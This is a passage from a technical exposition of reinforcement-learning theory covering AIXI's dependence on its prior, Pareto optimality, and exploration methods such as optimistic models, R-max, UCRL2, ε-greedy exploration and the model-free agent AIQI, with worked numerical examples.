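The construction also works with temporary punishment. Leike notes that with a bounded horizon, a similar prior can lock in the agent even if its class contains only ergodic MDPs. For example, suppose the policy depends only on the current state, and under the feared process any departure from it leads to 459 unrewarded steps before the process returns to normal. With $\gamma = 0.99$, these steps carry 99% of the discount weight. With the same ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of the feared process, a departure is worth at most about 0.06. If the horizon grows, 459 steps eventually carry a negligible share of the discount weight, so they no longer deter the agent and Hutter's theorem applies again.

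Leike and Hutter also define an indifference prior for an agent with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps. With two actions, the agent in effect believes that a hidden coin toss at every step decides whether the actions are swapped, so the effective action is random whichever one it chooses. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward and is Bayes-optimal, so the agent's behaviour depends entirely on how its builder breaks ties. Leike and Hutter concede that this prior is unnatural. The universal machine used to define it has no program of $m$ bits or fewer and has to be built for one particular lifetime.

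A bad prior harms a predictor far less than it harms AIXI. Replacing one universal machine with another changes the length of every shortest program by at most a constant, which is the length of a program that translates between the machines. If that program has 100 bits, the bound on Solomonoff's prediction errors for a deterministic sequence rises by about 100, and the predictor recovers. Leike and Hutter's results rule out any comparable guarantee for AIXI's rewards.

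### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Hutter proved in 2002 that the Bayes-optimal policy is Pareto optimal, with no conditions on the class of environments. This means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average value than the Bayes-optimal policy, which contradicts the definition of Bayes-optimality.

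Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that always takes the same action. Suppose a policy $\tilde\pi$ did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must choose different actions after some history that both can produce. Take the environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action, and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable even if $\pi$ is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. In it, $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the assumption.

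Hutter had also proved a stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality. If another policy gains value in some environments, it must lose at least as much in others, when each gain and loss is multiplied by the prior weight of its environment. A small loss in a simple environment can therefore offset a large gain in a complex one. For example, if the environment with the gain needs a program ten bits longer than the environment with the loss, it has 1/1,024 of the weight, so a loss of 0.001 can offset a gain as large as 1.

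Balanced Pareto optimality depends on the prior because it is equivalent to having the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\, V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi.$$

The score is an agent's average value over all computable environments, weighted by a prior, so AIXI gets the highest score by definition if it uses the same prior as the measure. If the priors differ, AIXI can score close to the minimum. Suppose the measure's prior gives weight 0.99 to an environment in which AIXI's first action gives reward 0 for ever and any other first action gives reward 1 for ever. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, while every agent that takes a different first action scores at least 0.99. If the measure instead uses the dogmatic prior for the policy "do nothing", doing nothing gets almost the highest possible score. AIXI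 can also score close to the minimum because its own prior is bad, when the measure uses a different prior.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, and that no remaining optimality result for it is both informative and independent of the prior. They trace the problem to discounting, which forces the agent to start exploiting before it knows much. Its choices then depend mainly on the prior, and if it explores too little, it keeps any bias in the prior.

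### Whether stopping is a mistake

In 2026, Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Orseau, restated the case for Bayesian planning, which is that AIXI has the highest expected reward of any agent under the universal prior. They added that an agent can explore too much as well as too little, and argued that the prior follows from first principles in algorithmic information theory and so is not arbitrary.

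The argument is hard to dispute when the prior describes real frequencies. Suppose that 40% of new treatments cure 90% of patients and the rest cure 10%. A doctor who keeps testing B after the first failure finds a few more good treatments, but also gives many more patients bad ones. Over a large number of new treatments, no doctor achieves more discounted cures than the Bayes-optimal one, who accepts from the start a probability of about 4% ($0.4 \times 1/9$) of overlooking a good treatment.

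Cohen and colleagues defend stopping exploration for a different reason. They prove that, under certain conditions, the exploration needed for asymptotic optimality leads to ruin, so they find it reasonable for AIXI to decide that exploring further isn't worth the risk. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing a huge opportunity.

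Leike and Hutter accept that the Bayes-optimal agent has the highest expected reward under its own prior, but object that this is true for every prior. Even the agent that predicts one bit in three is Bayes-optimal under its dogmatic prior. Bayes-optimality therefore gives a builder no reason to expect good behaviour from AIXI unless there is a separate reason to trust the prior. The doctor could have such a reason from statistics on past treatments, but there is no record of how often each computable environment occurs.

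The dispute therefore depends on whether anything singles out a good universal prior. The first principles that Genewein and colleagues cite favour simple environments, but simplicity varies with the universal machine used to measure it. Leike and Hutter describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to find natural machines by asking how easily each one simulates the others. It failed because the probability distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. One could also require short translation programs to and from some reference machine, but somebody would still have to choose that machine, and the requirement can still admit a dogmatic prior. The machine behind the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ can run the reference machine's programs with only five extra bits. Translation in the other direction requires a description of $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, which is short if both are simple.

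Genewein and colleagues concede part of this, writing that researchers often consider the choice of machine irrelevant in the limit, but that it may be a problem in practice. They suggest collecting as much data as possible from sources of interest and training an approximate universal predictor or agent on them. This would replace an arbitrary prior with one shaped by experience, but it would help with exploration only if the data include what happened when others took the actions that the agent would avoid.

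Dropping Bayes-optimality also has a drawback. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that an agent must explore excessively to be even weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including by taking actions it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Whether either standard is safe to adopt therefore depends on the environment. If mistakes are recoverable and the horizon grows, as in Hutter's ergodic processes, a builder can leave exploration to the Bayesian planner, and the prior affects only how long learning takes. With a fixed horizon or permanent traps, the builder has to examine the prior itself. In the treatment example with $\gamma = 0.99$, the doctor never tries B if the prior probability of the better case is below 1/101, so a builder who sets it that low without evidence prevents B from being tested.

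## Exploring by optimistic estimates

A builder who has no reason to trust the prior can stop averaging over it. An optimistic agent keeps a set $\mathcal{M}_t$ of environments that its history has not ruled out, and searches for the policy and the environment that together give the highest value:

$$(\pi_t,\nu_t) \in \arg\max_{\pi,\;\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t} V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}).$$

It then acts on $\pi_t$. On the machine where lever A pays 0.5 and lever B pays either 1 or 0, this agent pulls B first because it has not yet ruled out that B pays 1. A Bayes-optimal agent that assigns this a 5% probability keeps pulling A and never learns what B pays.

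As long as $\mathcal{M}_t$ contains the true environment $\mu$, the agent cannot underrate the best achievable value, and so

$$V^*_\mu - V^{\pi_t}_\mu \;\le\; V^{\pi_t}_{\nu_t} - V^{\pi_t}_\mu.$$

The right-hand side is the forecast error for the policy the agent follows. If the error is small, the policy is close to optimal, even if $\nu_t$ is wrong about every action the agent avoids. If the error is large, the agent's percepts tend to contradict $\nu_t$, which then drops out of the set.

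Sunehag and Hutter point out that an optimistic agent checks whether a policy is as good as it might be, but not whether it is bad or very bad. Suppose one option is worth between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that explores wherever its uncertainty is largest tests the first option, but an optimistic agent doesn't, because even that option's highest possible value, 0.3, is below the other's lowest, 0.7.

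### A fictitious trial for every action

The simplest way to make a table of counts optimistic is to add data that never occurred. *Feature Reinforcement Learning* adds one state to the MDP, in which the agent would stay forever and receive a reward far above any real one. The counts start as if every action in every state had led there once. After the agent has tried an action $n-1$ times in a state, the estimated probability that the action leads to the fictitious state is $1/n$, which is large only for actions the agent has rarely tried there. The agent plans greedily with these counts.

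Suppose that treatment A has cured 5 of 10 patients and treatment B has failed with its only patient. One fictitious trial worth 5 cures has the same effect for these two treatments.

| Treatment | Real cures and trials | Plain average | Score with the fictitious trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 10 | 0.50 | (5 + 5)/11 = 0.91 |
| B | 0 of 1 | 0 | (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5 |
| B, after four more failures | 0 of 5 | 0 | (0 + 5)/6 = 0.83 |

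The greedy agent never returns to B. The optimistic agent tries B again at once and goes back to A only if the next four patients also are not cured. B's score falls below 0.5, the cure rate of A, only when its failures outnumber its cures by ten. If B really cures 90% of patients, the probability of this is about one in 400 million.

But if B cures 55%, the same probability is about 16%, and the agent may settle on A permanently. The influence of a single fictitious trial shrinks like $1/n$, faster than the typical error of an average, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The agent therefore needs a very large fictitious reward to tell apart nearly equal actions.

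In a world with several states, the Bellman equation carries the optimism back to earlier decisions. The agent in the earlier example stays in the hall for a reward of 0.2 because it has never opened the box in the next room. With a fictitious state worth 5 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimated values are 5 for opening the box, 4.75 for going to the room and about 4.3 for staying, so the agent goes to the room and opens the box. The fictitious trial also distorts the agent's estimates for a long time. After 99 openings, each with a reward of 1, the estimate for opening is still at least 1.37.

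Hutter took this device from Szita and Lőrincz's *The many faces of optimism* (2018), the extended version of a 2008 conference paper. They call the fictitious state the Garden of Eden and their algorithm the optimistic initial model. An older method starts all value estimates high and lets experience lower them. That works for Q-learning, but not for an agent that plans to convergence with a model, because the solution of the Bellman equation doesn't depend on the starting values. Szita and Lőrincz therefore put the optimism into the model, where only real trials can reduce it. Their agent computes the value from real rewards and the value from the Garden of Eden separately, then acts on the sum. This lets the builder read the first value alone, or switch exploration off by dropping the second.

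### Known states and confidence intervals

Two earlier algorithms sort states into known and unknown ones. A state is known once the agent has tried its actions often enough to estimate their effects precisely. In Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh's E3 ("explicit explore or exploit"), the agent takes the least-tried action whenever it is in an unknown state. In a known state, it computes two plans, one that maximises reward within the known states and one that maximises the chance of reaching an unknown state. It follows the first plan if it is good enough, and the second otherwise.

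Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002), in *R-MAX*, removed the explicit choice. Their algorithm starts from a model in which every action in every state returns the maximal reward, and always follows the policy that is optimal in its current model. In Szita and Lőrincz's summary, this works because the model is accurate on known states and overestimates the value of all others. If the policy almost never reaches an unknown state, its value in the model is close to its real value, and it is nearly optimal. Otherwise it has a fair chance of reaching an unknown state, where the algorithm collects data. With 100 states, 4 actions and 50 required trials of each action in each state, the algorithm can collect such data at most 20,000 times. E3 and R-max were the first algorithms proven to find a near-optimal policy in polynomial time.

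Confidence-interval methods need no threshold. *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents UCRL2, an algorithm that keeps all MDPs whose rewards and transition probabilities lie within confidence intervals around the observed frequencies. It picks the MDP and policy with the highest average reward, follows the policy until the number of trials of some action in some state has doubled, and recomputes. For the two treatments, a standard 95% interval has an upper limit of 0.93 for A and 1, the maximum, for B, so the agent tries B. Two more failures lower B's upper limit to 0.78. The algorithm's confidence level rises over time, so the interval of an action without new data slowly widens, and the agent eventually tests that action again.

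Jaksch and colleagues measure the difficulty of an MDP by its diameter $D$, the average number of steps that the best policy needs to get from one state to another, for the worst pair of states. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret after $T$ steps is at most of order

$$D S \sqrt{A T},$$

up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can guarantee less than order $\sqrt{DSAT}$. The bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$, which is about 14 for 20 states and a diameter of 10. If the agent can enter a state from which it cannot return, the diameter is infinite and the upper bound is empty.

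The theorems don't establish which algorithm learns fastest on a given problem. Szita and Lőrincz compared total rewards over 5,000 steps in SixArms, a test problem with six levers whose chances of winning fall from 1 to 0.01 as their rewards rise from 50 to 6,000. E3 earned 1.6 million, R-max 2.8 million, two interval methods 9.2 and 9.5 million, and the optimistic initial model 10.0 million. R-max probably earned less than the optimistic initial model because it doesn't use its data on a state until it has many trials, whereas the optimistic initial model uses every observation immediately. In RiverSwim, a chain of six states with a large reward at the upstream end, all five algorithms were within about 6% of one another.

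These results depend on tuning. The theorem for the optimistic initial model requires a fictitious reward that grows with the square of the largest real reward and with $1/(1-\gamma)^3$. In the experiments, Szita and Lőrincz chose the fictitious reward by a coarse search and used 2,000 for RiverSwim, less than the task's real upstream reward of 10,000.

### Optimism without states

In a general environment no situation recurs, so an agent cannot base its optimism on visit counts. Sunehag and Hutter have the agent choose optimistically among whole environments or priors, and first ask whether such an agent is still rational. The usual rationality axioms imply a single prior. One of them requires an agent to accept a bet exactly when it rejects the opposite bet. Sunehag and Hutter require only that an agent that rejects a bet accepts the opposite one, so it may be willing to accept either.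 An agent that satisfies the weaker axioms behaves as though it had a set of priors and accepted every bet with a positive expected payoff under at least one of them. Holding both sides of a bet at once could guarantee a loss, but an agent that takes one action at a time never holds both.

They recommend the weaker axioms for an agent that cannot plan over its whole life. Such an agent undervalues the information from a test. Optimism makes up for this because the agent tests lever B for the reward the lever might give, rather than to use the result later.

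Their convergence theorem for a single prior concerns AIXI itself, or any other Bayes-optimal agent. Suppose that the mixture $\xi$ gives the true environment positive weight and that from some time on

$$V^*_\xi(h_{<t}) \ge V^*_\mu(h_{<t}).$$

Then the agent's value converges with probability one to the best achievable value. On-policy convergence makes the forecast error vanish, and the condition rules out lasting underestimation.

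The condition is hard to meet with an ordinary prior, but a builder can add an environment to the class to meet it, which serves the same purpose as the fictitious trial. On the line of six positions whose far end gives a reward of either 1 or −1, the walk there had an estimated value of −0.15, so the agent stayed at the start. Suppose the class also contains a third environment, in which the far end gives a reward of 3, and each of the three has a probability of one third. The estimated value of the walk rises to 0.44, which is above its true value of 0.31 when the reward is 1. The agent therefore walks to the end, and the reward there shows it which environment it is in.

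A set of priors makes the condition easier to satisfy. The optimistic version of AIXI maximises $V^\pi_\xi$ over all policies and over a finite set $\Xi$ of mixtures. Each mixture must still give the true environment positive weight, but at any late time only one of them, not always the same one, has to assign a high enough value to the future. The proof is harder because the agent may plan with a different mixture at every step, so Sunehag and Hutter join the mixtures it uses into one composite environment. The value of the agent's policy in this composite is never below the best achievable value in the true environment. Every mixture's predictions under the agent's own policy converge to the truth, and so do the composite's.

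This offers some protection against a bad prior. Suppose $\Xi$ contains an ordinary universal mixture and the dogmatic prior built from it, under which any departure from "do nothing" probably ends all reward. The dogmatic prior never assigns a policy a higher value than the ordinary one does, so it doesn't affect the maximum, and the agent acts as though it had only the ordinary prior. Sunehag and Hutter suggest picking several natural-seeming universal machines instead of arguing over one, and say that this alleviates the problem of choosing a machine without fully resolving it. A full resolution is impossible because no deterministic agent is strongly optimal in every computable environment. For any finite set of priors, the condition must therefore fail in some of these environments.

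### Discarding hypotheses

The guarantees become much stronger if the agent knows a finite class that contains the true environment and every environment in the class is deterministic. The agent picks the environment and policy with the highest value, follows that policy until a percept contradicts that environment, deletes every contradicted environment and picks again. Under geometric discounting, the chosen environment stays the most optimistic until evidence contradicts it, so the agent has no reason to switch earlier. A class of $N$ environments allows at most $N-1$ contradictions. After the last contradiction, the agent is exactly optimal, though it may still be wrong about actions it doesn't take.

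The same argument limits the number of serious errors. If the agent's value is more than $\varepsilon$ below the best achievable, a contradiction must follow within about one effective horizon. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the number of such steps is at most

$$(N-1)\,\frac{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}{1-\gamma}.$$

For ten environments, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is about 2,070 steps. MERL's bound for ten noisy environments is far larger, mainly because a surprising percept seldom rules out a stochastic environment.

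For a finite class of $N$ stochastic environments, Sunehag and Hutter's agent deletes an environment when the probability it assigns to the history falls below a fraction $z$ of the highest probability assigned by any remaining environment. With probability at least $1 - z(N-1)$, the agent never deletes the true environment and the agent's value converges to the optimum. With ten environments and $z = 0.001$, that probability is at least 99.1%. A smaller $z$ raises this lower bound but slows the elimination of false environments.

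When the class is countably infinite, the most optimistic environment may always be one that the agent has not tested. The agent therefore starts with a few environments and admits more over time, with a budget $N(t)$ that caps the number admitted by step $t$. For deterministic environments and an agent that cares only about the next reward, the number of errors by step $t$ stays below $N(t)$ plus a constant. If $N(t)/t$ goes to zero, the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal. If $N(t) = \sqrt{t}$, the budget accounts for fewer than 1,000 errors in the first million steps. But if the true environment is number 1,000 on the list, the agent cannot admit it until about step 1,000,000. It may err at every step before that, and the constant includes all those errors.

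### Learning laws instead of environments

A bound that grows with the number of environments is useless for large classes. Sunehag and Hutter improve it by breaking environments into laws. They treat each observation as a list of features, and a law predicts some of these features from the history and the next action. A set of laws defines an environment if their predictions never conflict and together cover every feature. When a percept contradicts a law, the agent deletes the law and every environment that contains it.

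In one example, the agent always sees the same list of $m$ binary features but doesn't know in advance which list it will be. There are $2^m$ such environments, built from only $2m$ laws, one for each possible value of each feature. The bound depends on the number of laws minus the smallest number that makes up a complete environment. For $m = 20$, 40 laws produce about a million environments, and there can be at most 20 contradictions. With the same discount factor and tolerance as before, the limit on serious errors falls from about 240 million steps to about 4,600.

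The entries of the transition table play a similar role in a finite MDP. Some classes do not decompose this way. The combination lock gives no hint until all its digits are right, so a law about a single digit predicts nothing the agent can observe, and the agent still has to try the codes one by one.

### What optimism costs

An optimistic agent ignores how likely the best case is. Sunehag and Hutter accept that it may prefer an option worth between 0.2 and 0.85 to one worth between 0.7 and 0.8. If all values in each range are equally likely, the first option is worth 0.525 on average and the second 0.75, so the agent gives up 0.225 in expectation for a possible gain of at most 0.15 per trial.

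The losses from such tests add up when there are many untried actions. Suppose a doctor has a treatment with a cure rate of 50% and a thousand new ones, of which one cures 90% of patients and the others cure 10% each. With a fictitious trial worth 5, every new treatment starts with a score of 5, and the doctor eventually gives each to at least five patients. Around 2,000 fewer patients are cured than if they had all received the old treatment, and the one good treatment needs another 5,000 patients to make up the difference. A Bayes-optimal doctor who knows these frequencies and discounts by 0.99 per patient tests none of the new treatments. Whether optimism is worthwhile therefore depends on how many patients are still to come.

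The method also depends on the width of the agent's confidence intervals. If they are too narrow, they may exclude the truth. The inequality at the start of the section then no longer holds, and the agent can get stuck as a greedy one does. If the intervals are too wide, the agent keeps testing actions that its data have already shown to be inferior.

Optimism also draws the agent towards dangerous unknowns. R-max assigns the maximal reward to every untried action, including harmful ones such as driving off a cliff. As the agent learns about its ordinary options, the untried ones look more attractive by comparison. The guarantees for finite MDPs assume, in some form, that the agent can recover from what it tries.

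### Optimism in learned neural models

When the model is a neural network, the set of environments that the evidence allows has no simple description, and searching it for the best one is usually infeasible. Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *SOMBRL*, describe the most efficient direct method they know of. The network predicts the next state as a mean $\mu(x,u)$ with an uncertainty $\sigma(x,u)$, where $x$ is the present state and $u$ the control input. The planner gets an additional, imaginary control $\eta$, with components between −1 and 1, that selects where in the range of uncertainty the next state falls:

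$$x' = \mu(x,u) + \beta\,\sigma(x,u)\,\eta.$$

Here $\beta$ sets the width of the range, and $\sigma$ and $\eta$ are multiplied component by component. In planning, the agent chooses $\eta$ along with its actions, so it in effect picks the outcome it prefers within the range. This makes planning harder because it adds one control for every dimension of the state. A simulated humanoid with 21 controls and 67 state dimensions becomes a planning problem with 88 controls.

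Sukhija and colleagues replace the imaginary controls with a bonus. Their agent plans in the mean model and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} r(x_t,u_t) + \lambda\,\|\sigma(x_t,u_t)\|\Big].$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is the greedy agent, and with a very large $\lambda$ the agent explores without regard to reward. They prove that for a suitable $\lambda$ this sum is, with high probability, at least the true return of every policy. This holds because the error in the mean model's estimate of a policy's return is limited by the model's uncertainty about the states and actions the policy passes through, and the bonus covers that error. Maximising the sum is therefore optimistic even though the agent never searches through alternative models, and for many common kinds of smooth dynamics its regret per episode goes to zero. In experiments on two small control tasks, the method with imaginary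 controls needed about three times as much computing time.

The proof relies on Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model whose uncertainty has an exact formula, and extends to other models only if they are well calibrated. For neural networks, Sukhija and colleagues train an ensemble and use the disagreement between its predictions as $\sigma$. But networks trained on the same data can all make the same wrong prediction. If every network predicts that the box in the next room is empty, the disagreement is zero and the agent gets no bonus for looking. Sukhija and colleagues also tune $\lambda$ instead of using the one from the proof, and in their neural experiments they mostly do this automatically.

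Mete and colleagues avoid uncertainty estimates altogether by going back to adaptive control. There, a controller that fits its model by maximum likelihood can settle on one that underrates the best achievable reward, and in 1982 Kumar and Becker countered this with a bias in the opposite direction. Their method chooses the model $p$ that maximises

$$\alpha(t)\,\max_\pi J(p,\pi) \;+\; \frac{1}{t}\sum_{\tau<t} \log p(s_{\tau+1}\mid s_\tau,a_\tau),$$

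where $J(p,\pi)$ is the reward that policy $\pi$ earns in model $p$. The weight $\alpha(t)$ must go to zero, so that the bias cannot override evidence that keeps accumulating. But $t\,\alpha(t)$ must grow without limit, so that the bias eventually outweighs any fixed amount of evidence.

Suppose the doctor, who knows that A cures 50% of patients and that B cures either 90% or 10%, uses the biased estimate with $\alpha(t) = 1/\sqrt{t}$. One failure of B lowers the log-likelihood of the 90% model by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ relative to the 10% model. The best treatment yields 0.4 more cures per patient under the 90% model than under the 10% model, so the bias towards the 90% model, after multiplication by $t$, is $0.4\sqrt{t}$. This exceeds 2.2 once $t$ passes 30, and the doctor then tries B again. The Bayes-optimal doctor with a discount factor of 0.9 abandoned B forever after the same failure.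 If B cures only 10%, the doctor with the biased estimate gives it to about 230 of the first million patients.

A neural world model has too many parameters for this maximisation, so Mete and colleagues approximate it with gradients. The current policy acts inside the world model, which produces imagined trajectories. For each imagined step, the agent computes the advantage $A_\ell$, which measures how much better the trajectory turned out than the agent's value estimate for that point. Training then adds to the usual loss the term

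$$-\alpha(t)\sum_{\ell} A_\ell \,\log p_\phi(s_{\ell+1}\mid s_\ell,a_\ell),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the parameters of the world model, together with a term that keeps the predictions from becoming too certain. Lowering this loss makes transitions with favourable outcomes more probable in the model and unfavourable ones less so. It is the same computation that many algorithms use to improve a policy, applied to the model's predictions instead of the agent's actions. The ordinary loss continues to fit the model to real data, so the bias has most effect where data are scarce.

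Kumar and Becker's convergence proof doesn't cover this approximation. The added term changes the predicted transitions but not the predicted rewards, and it can only raise the probability of outcomes that already occur in the imagined trajectories. If the model predicts the same reward everywhere because the agent has never found a better one, all the advantages are close to zero, so the term gives the agent no direction in which to explore.

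## Exploring by random actions or sampled models

An agent can explore without bonuses, confidence intervals or a search for the best possible environment. The simplest method is to pick an action uniformly at random with some small probability $\tau$ and otherwise take the action with the highest estimate. Textbooks call this ε-greedy exploration. (The symbol $\tau$ avoids confusion with the tolerance $\varepsilon$.)

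### Occasional random actions

With two treatments and $\tau = 0.1$, each treatment goes to at least 5% of patients. Suppose again that A cures 50% and B cures 90%, and that the first patient on A recovers while the first on B does not. The greedy agent then gives A to every later patient. The agent with random actions still gives B to 5% of patients, and B's average usually overtakes A's within the first hundred patients.

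After that, the agent still gives A to 5% of patients, which loses $0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.02$ cures per patient. The greedy agent has about a 7% chance of losing 0.4 cures per patient, an average loss of about 0.027. Random exploration therefore reduces the average loss only slightly in this problem. It replaces a small risk of a large permanent loss with a small, certain loss.

A falling exploration rate reduces that loss. With a rate of $1/\sqrt{t}$, the agent makes about 2,000 random choices in the first million, and about half of them are B. The rest lose about 400 cures, compared with 20,000 at a constant rate of 10%. But the rate must not fall too fast. At $1/t^2$, the agent makes fewer than two random choices on average over its whole lifetime.

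In a world with several states, the agent may need several lucky choices in a row. The agent in the hall gets 0.2 per step for staying and has never opened the box in the next room. With $\tau = 0.1$, it goes to the room with probability 0.05, and once there, it opens the box with probability 0.05. It takes about 420 steps on average to reach the room and open the box.

Random exploration becomes impractical when reaching the reward takes a longer sequence of correct actions. Suppose there are 20 rooms with two doors each. The correct door leads to the next room, the wrong one leads back to the first, and the only reward is behind the last correct door. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability $2^{-20}$ per attempt, about one in a million, and needs about two million choices on average to reach the reward. Each additional room roughly doubles this number.

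Trying to earn reward can make exploration worse. If every wrong door gives a reward of 0.01, an agent that has learned this prefers the wrong door in every room it knows. With $\tau = 0.1$ it takes the right door only 5% of the time, so the probability of passing all 20 rooms can fall to $0.05^{20}$, about $10^{-26}$.

The problem itself is easy if the agent can see which room it is in. An optimistic agent that remembers where each door leads chooses wrongly at most once per room, so it fails at most 20 times. Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, cite earlier work showing that the regret of ε-greedy exploration in finite MDPs can grow exponentially with the time horizon. In bandits the regret is less severe, but it still grows faster than under the best algorithms.

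### When added noise is enough

Simchowitz and Foster study the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard problem in control engineering for which random exploration works as well as any method can. It uses the linear system from the section on value estimates, whose next state is $Ax + Bu$ plus random noise $w$, with $A$ and $B$ unknown. The controller has to keep down a cost that grows with the squares of the state $x$ and the input $u$.

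A controller that always sets $u = Kx$ learns only the sum $A + BK$, which for $K = -0.5$ is the same for $A = 1, B = 1$ as for $A = 1.5, B = 2$. Now let it add a random number $g$ of its own to each input. The next state becomes

$$(A + BK)x + Bg + w = 0.5x + Bg + w.$$

The controller knows $g$, so it can measure how strongly the next state responds to $g$. The response is 1 in one case and 2 in the other. Once the controller knows $B$, it can work out $A$ from the sum.

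More noise gives better estimates but raises the cost. Noise with variance $\sigma^2$ adds a cost proportional to $\sigma^2$ at every step. After $t$ steps, the squared error in the estimate of $B$ is about $1/(t\sigma^2)$, and using the resulting, slightly wrong controller adds a cost proportional to that squared error. The two added costs balance when $\sigma^2$ is about $1/\sqrt{t}$. Each is then about $1/\sqrt{t}$ per step, so their total over $T$ steps is of order $\sqrt{T}$.

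Simchowitz and Foster prove that no algorithm can do better. With $d_x$ state dimensions and $d_u$ input dimensions, the regret of their noisy controller grows like

$$\sqrt{d_u^2\, d_x\, T},$$

up to logarithmic factors. For every algorithm and every system that isn't degenerate, there is a nearby system on which the algorithm's regret is at least of this order. Researchers had conjectured that logarithmic regret was possible. The proof uses the same ambiguity as above. An algorithm that stays close to one control law cannot tell a whole family of systems apart, and departing from the law costs reward.

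Noise is enough here because every small push shows up in the next state, and what the controller learns about $B$ in one state holds in all others. The controller also doesn't need to make a long sequence of correct choices to reach a reward. The constants can be large, however. Simchowitz and Foster's bound on the extra cost from estimation errors has a factor of $142\,\lVert P\rVert^8$, where the matrix $P$ describes the long-run cost of controlling the system. This factor is about 36,000 when the norm of $P$ is 2.

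### An agent that predicts its own returns

Random exploration also gives guarantees in general environments, if the agent has unlimited time. The agent AIQI, from *A Model-Free Universal AI*, combines it with a Bayesian predictor of returns. AIQI has no model of its percepts and does no planning. Its designer chooses a return horizon $H$ that leaves out only a small share $\eta$ of the discount weight, a number of levels $M$ and an exploration rate $\tau$. The agent then works as follows:

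1. It computes the discounted reward over $H$ steps from each past moment and rounds it down to a multiple of $1/M$.
2. It inserts these returns into its history. A return becomes known only $H$ steps later, so the agent keeps $N \ge H$ copies of the history, each with a return at every $N$th position, and offsets the copies so that one of them always has its next gap at the present step.
3. A Bayesian mixture over many possible return-predictors reads the appropriate copy. For each available action, it gives a probability to every possible value of the coming return.
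4. The agent averages these values to get an estimate $\hat{Q}(h,a)$ for each action.
5. With probability $1-\tau$ it takes the action with the highest estimate, and otherwise a uniformly random one.

The guarantee is strong asymptotic optimality with tolerance $\varepsilon$. It holds for geometric discounting if

$$\tau \le \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10}, \qquad M \ge \frac{10}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}, \qquad \eta \le \frac{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}{10}, \qquad N \ge H + \log_\gamma \frac{\varepsilon}{5}.$$

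For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent may act at random on at most one step in 10,000. It needs 10,000 levels of return, a return horizon of 917 steps and 1,307 copies of the history.

The proof starts from on-policy convergence, meaning that the mixture comes to predict the agent's returns correctly on the histories the agent produces. Because the agent takes every action with probability at least $\tau$ divided by the number of actions, these histories include every action, so the estimates become accurate for all of them.

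Each estimate assumes that the agent will return to its usual behaviour after the action. This is enough to improve the behaviour step by step. The agent in the hall, with $\gamma = 0.9$, usually leaves the room when it is there, and leaving is worth 0.18. Opening the box once and then leaving as usual is worth $0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.18 \approx 0.26$, so the agent starts to open the box. That raises the value of being in the room, which makes going there better than staying in the hall. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that the agent's whole policy is close to optimal if no single change of action brings a noticeable gain anywhere along the path an optimal policy would take.

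The difficulty with random actions still grows exponentially with the number of steps. With two actions, a given sequence of $k$ actions has a probability of at least $(\tau/2)^k$, so the bound on the prediction error after such a sequence is weaker by a factor of $(2/\tau)^k$. For the parameters above, the proof uses a horizon of about 390 steps, which makes the factor about $10^{1677}$. The theorem holds because the original error goes to zero and so eventually becomes small enough to offset any fixed factor, but it does not bound how long this takes.

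AIQI is also close to Bayes-optimal in the long run. This is compatible with AIXI being Bayes-optimal but not asymptotically optimal, because the two agents reach different histories. By the time AIQI's guarantee takes effect, its random actions have collected evidence that AIXI may never see.

### The grain of truth

The theorem assumes that AIQI's class of return-predictors contains the true one. AIXI needs a similar assumption only about its environment. AIQI's returns depend on its environment and on its own future actions, which depend on its predictor, so the class has to contain a correct description of an agent that uses the class.

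The assumption is called a "grain of truth" and comes from game theory. Leike explains that a Bayesian player learns to predict the other players if its prior gives their policies positive probability. But the other players may be reasoning about the first in the same way. If each player's class contains only policies simpler than the player itself, no player's class contains the other players' actual policies.

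Reflective oracles can solve this problem. A reflective oracle is an idealised device that answers questions about the outputs of randomised programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. It avoids contradictions by answering at random in some borderline cases. AIQI's own returns belong to the class if the class contains every return-predictor that a program with access to the oracle can estimate, such a program can also estimate the environment, and the agent is free to break ties at random.

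Leike used reflective oracles to construct a large class of environments that contains a grain of truth and is computable in the limit. When several agents use Thompson sampling over this class, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain much by changing only its own policy. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves a similar result for several AIQI agents.

### Learning from somebody else's behaviour

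Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies also covers a Bayesian agent that takes over from another policy, but AIQI has no such guarantee. AIQI learns what returns followed each action, and if another agent chose the later actions, those returns reflect how well that agent acted.

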